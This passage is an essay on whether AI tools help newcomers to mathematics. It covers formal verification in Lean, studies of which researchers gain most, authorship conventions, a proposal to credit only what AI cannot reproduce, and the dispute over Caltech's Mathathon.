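Success stories also leave out the people who tried and failed. If a model solves one problem in 50, a trained mathematician can find the mistakes in the other 49 proofs herself. A newcomer who can't find them either gives up or sends all 50 proofs to experts. If 100 newcomers sent in their proofs and each proof took half an hour to check, experts would spend 2,500 hours to find 100 correct ones.

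If newcomers have the model write its proofs in Lean, experts need to check only the formal statement. Lean may therefore do more than a better chatbot to help outsiders produce sound mathematics. Biology and machine learning have no equivalent, so newcomers to those fields need someone experienced to notice errors such as the wrong control group or test data that leaked into the training data.

Newcomers can also do useful work without solving problems. *oai-math-revised* (Nellore, Schmitt and colleagues, 2026) invites students and enthusiasts, as well as professors, to improve OpenAI's write-ups, which can be hard to follow and lack citations. A student probably learns more from repairing a write-up than from prompting a model for a new one. The project still needs volunteers to review the repairs, so it too depends on unpaid experts, whose work in this case improves a company's papers.

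### Whether AI helps weaker or stronger researchers more

Studies of researchers mostly compare gains by age and experience. Kwon and Yang found that junior scholars gained more than senior ones, with the gain shrinking by roughly 1% for each year of experience. The social-science study described in ProMarket also found larger effects early in careers. But junior researchers are not necessarily weaker, and they may gain more because they have more time to learn the tools or more need to publish. The preprint that reported the largest gains for the best scientists shouldn't count for either side, because it was the materials study that MIT disowned.

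People often cite evidence from outside research to argue that AI helps less skilled people more. Han (2026), in *AI-Augmented Peer Review and Scientific Productivity*, mentions a randomised trial by Noy and Zhang in which ChatGPT made people much more productive at writing tasks, and lower-skilled workers gained most. The trial provides stronger causal evidence than any of the studies of researchers. Because it tested writing, its results may well apply to a researcher's cover letters and abstracts, but they are less likely to apply to work where the user has to notice that a fluent answer is wrong.

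Suppose an expert and a novice each get 100 results from the same model, and only 20 are correct. Both keep all the correct ones, but the expert spots 90% of the wrong results and the novice spots 30%.

| | Correct results kept | Wrong results kept | Total kept | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 20 | 8 | 28 | 71% |
| Novice | 20 | 56 | 76 | 26% |
| Either of them, with a perfect automatic check | 20 | 0 | 20 | 100% |

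Judged by the number of papers, AI would appear to have helped the novice almost three times as much as the expert, but most of the novice's papers would be wrong, and a measure of trustworthy work would favour the expert. If every result could be checked perfectly, the two would do equally well. AI therefore probably narrows the gap between strong and weak researchers where a computer can check the answer, and widens it where checking depends on judgement. Nobody seems to have tested this with scientists of different ability, which would require a measure of their ability from before they used AI.

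### Getting sound work read

A newcomer with a correct and interesting result still has to persuade someone to read it. Editors once took polished prose as a rough sign of care, which was unfair to people who wrote poor English. Now that polished prose no longer indicates care, Kusumegi and colleagues warn that editors and reviewers may rely more on an author's pedigree and institution. The anonymous mathematician on Proofs and Prompts has the same fear about hiring committees, and thinks departments could respond to higher output by demanding more papers from everyone.

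As Tumpach points out, committees rely on reputation because understanding a difficult paper takes much longer than they have to make a decision. A flood of papers leaves them even less time for each one. arXiv's measures against the flood also fall partly on outsiders, since a new author now needs an endorsement from an established one, and people without colleagues in the field have fewer people to ask.

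AI might also help unknown authors get read. Tumpach suggests asking a model to compare the results stated in a paper's abstract with those proved in the paper. This takes very little time, and the instruction is the same whether or not the author is famous. She would combine AI reviews with human ones because she expects them to have different biases.

There is some evidence that AI search already helps less prominent work. Kusumegi and colleagues compared visits to arXiv from Bing and Google before and after February 2023, when Bing got a chatbot based on GPT-4. Afterwards, Bing's users opened books 26.3% more often, relative to Google's, and found papers with fewer citations. Authors who took up AI also cited work that was 2.34% less prominent than before. That change is small, but it contradicts the fear that models would send everyone to the same famous papers. But the benefit applies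 to papers that are already public, so it doesn't help researchers whose submissions are still awaiting review.

### Whose name goes on a proof

Recognition for a proof also depends on who counts as its author. Trombetti (2026), in *ProofForum*, describes a case in which someone gets a proof from an AI system after hundreds of prompts. The person chose the problem, wrote the prompts, guided the search and selected the final argument, while the system generated the mathematical text. Trombetti doubts that journals can handle such results, so he proposes a public website where mathematicians can examine, correct and properly attribute them.

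Mathematicians and AI companies use three conventions for authorship. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which thousands of mathematicians have signed, reserves authorship for people. Math Scholar's *Mathematicians address artificial intelligence* lists its recommendations, which include "Affirm the humanity of authorship" and "Welcome new contributors", as well as disclosing the use of tools and keeping responsibility for correctness. OpenAI signs its papers as a company. According to the European Mathematical Society, OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper names the company as the author and acknowledges that mathematicians and AI models produced the work together. Anthropic lists Claude as an author, according to Quanta Magazine's article on authorship.

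The Leiden rule most benefits a newcomer who obtains a proof from a model, because it makes her the author. But she then has to answer for every step, which she may be unable to do. Listing the model as an author shows more accurately where the argument came from, but a model has no reputation to lose if the argument fails. When a company signs as a whole, readers can't tell who contributed what. That matters little to a company selling a product, but a young mathematician on the team might need the credit to get her next job.

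### Crediting only what AI can't reproduce

In *Evaluating mathematical merit*, Guo (2026) proposes subtracting from a paper everything that standard AI tools can reproduce, even if a person did it by hand, instead of asking who or what produced each step. Credit would go to what remains, such as choosing the problem, making a decisive observation, creating a concept or organising a theory, and to taking responsibility for the mathematics. Guo would apply the same baseline to every paper because nobody can reliably tell from a text's style whether its author secretly used AI.

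Suppose Marta, a schoolteacher, takes an open problem from a public list and gives it to an ordinary commercial model. After many attempts, the model produces a proof that Lean accepts. Marta gets almost no credit under Guo's rule, because somebody else chose and stated the problem, the model found the argument, and she can't take much responsibility for mathematics she doesn't understand. The rule is fair in one respect, since a famous professor who had found the same proof by hand would get no credit for the argument either.

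But suppose Marta had noticed, while working through small cases, that the problem becomes much easier if she counts pairs instead of single objects. The model solves the problem only with this hint. Guo's rule would give her credit for a decisive observation, although she has no degree and the model wrote every line of the proof. A committee that looked only at her background, or only at who wrote the text, would probably miss her contribution.

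Applying the rule is harder. If the model finds Marta's first proof once in 50 attempts, a committee that runs it ten times has an 82% chance of failing to reproduce the proof, and may then wrongly credit her with the model's work. Models also improve, so an argument that none could find when its author submitted it in March may be routine by October. The committee would therefore have to use the models that were available in March.

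The rule can also favor researchers with more money. Suppose a rich laboratory spends $200,000 running agents on a problem and gets a proof that an ordinary subscription could not produce. If "standard tools" means what most people can afford, the proof still counts after the subtraction, and the laboratory gets credit for a result that came from its budget. If it means the best tools anywhere, outsiders cannot run the test. Tumpach's proposal that every paper should disclose the resources behind it would help, because a committee could at least see how much the laboratory spent.

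AI helps newcomers most with technical work, which Guo would stop rewarding. People learn to choose good problems and invent useful concepts partly from advisers, visitors and seminars, so Guo's rule might favour students from strong departments even more than today's system does.

However, giving no credit for prompted proofs would have the clear benefit of reducing competition for reviewers, because people would have little reason to send these proofs to journals. The theorems could still go into a public library of formal proofs for anyone to use. That would fit the view of András Juhász of Oxford, who argues in Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026) that the goal is to enlarge public knowledge, whether people or AI make the discoveries.

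### Who chooses the problems

Juhász also argues that mathematicians shouldn't keep problems unsolved just to protect a familiar way of working. Few of his opponents would describe their position that way. Harris (2026) explains in *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI* that he helped write the Leiden Declaration to preserve his discipline's autonomy. Math Scholar describes the danger as companies dominating research and favoring results that suit automated methods over more important ones.

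AI could also discourage mathematicians from sharing promising research directions. Willison (2026) quotes Terence Tao's warning that even a rumour that someone is working on a problem can now set off a massive AI effort to solve it first. Mathematicians with many colleagues would still hear about promising directions in private, but secrecy would hurt students in small departments most because they rely on what people say in public.

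Calegari (2026), in *Mathematics has changed. Let's act like it*, is less worried about companies taking over mathematics. He calls some of the ideas in OpenAI's October papers tremendous, but says they barely advanced the central problems of the Langlands programme, a vast set of conjectures linking different parts of mathematics. He thinks solving all of those problems would still leave work to do in number theory. He advises mathematicians to concentrate on hiring, publishing and training, which they control far more than trillion-dollar companies.

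Researchers can keep some control over the direction of their field by publishing open problems. Colbrook (2026), in *AIM*, has started a public list for applied mathematics, giving each problem a precise statement, its motivation and references. He hopes it will help students and early-career researchers in particular to shape what comes next. Anyone can use such a list, including a company looking for its next benchmark, so it lets newcomers propose problems but doesn't guarantee them time to work on them.

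### The dispute over Caltech's Mathathon

All of these questions came up in an argument about a student event at the California Institute of Technology. According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, the event began in August 2026, when Caiman Moreno-Earle, a 19-year-old undergraduate, suggested that he and his friends lock themselves in a basement with AI for 40 hours and try to solve open problems. The students asked Anthropic for $1 million in computing credits, expecting perhaps $50,000, and Anthropic agreed to the full amount. OpenAI promised the same amount.

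According to its website, the Caltech Mathathon would have 100 teams use leading models to solve open conjectures and build new theories. The teams would then defend their results before mathematicians, who would assess how well the teams understood them. The organisers planned to award one round of prizes at the event and another after giving other mathematicians time to check the results.

Tasmin Chu, a graduate student at Caltech, drafted *Open Letter about the Mathathon* (Chu and colleagues, 2026), a protest that attracted about 2,000 signatures. The signatories objected that undergraduates might lack the expertise to check what they produced, leaving other mathematicians to check it afterwards without pay. They feared that AI companies would take the credit for talented students' work, and that people already working on the same problems might have to abandon them. They also argued that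 forty hours was too short to understand, solve and explain a problem.

Chu and colleagues also objected to the money. Two million dollars among 100 teams is $20,000 each, and they saw no reasonable future in which every mathematician gets that much to prove a result. The students could have replied that they were opening up tools that normally only employees of AI companies get to use so freely. By those companies' standards, $20,000 was not very large, since OpenAI's median researcher would use it up in a little over eight days.

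Tao and the Caltech professor Sergei Gukov got the two sides talking. Mayla Ward, a graduate student who had signed the letter, suggested that the teams look for new proofs of old results instead. Brian Zhao, one of the organisers, told Quanta Magazine that they had realised "you didn't have to solve an open problem to push mathematics forward". Meanwhile, OpenAI dropped its sponsorship, and Anthropic and the organisers agreed to stop working together. A non-profit led by Tao and the trading firm XTX Markets took over the funding and logistics.

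In late September the two sides announced the new format in a joint statement. The organisers would publish a list of problems and give the teams 40 hours to work on them. Some of the teams would then spend two months revising and writing up their results with mentors. The event was planned for mid-November.

This answers several of the objections well. The theorems have been known for decades, so nobody can be beaten to proving them, and a faulty new proof does not cast doubt on the result. The mentors will have agreed to check the proofs, although only some teams will have a mentor. A shorter proof that people can follow is also closer to what the letter's signatories value than another solved conjecture. The new format still relies on a sponsor's money, so it isn't a model for giving everyone access, but it does give some newcomers a say in what is worth doing. Zhao, a student himself,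 has begun compiling the list of proofs to improve, including one of more than 250 pages that filled an entire issue of the *Pacific Journal of Mathematics* in 1963.
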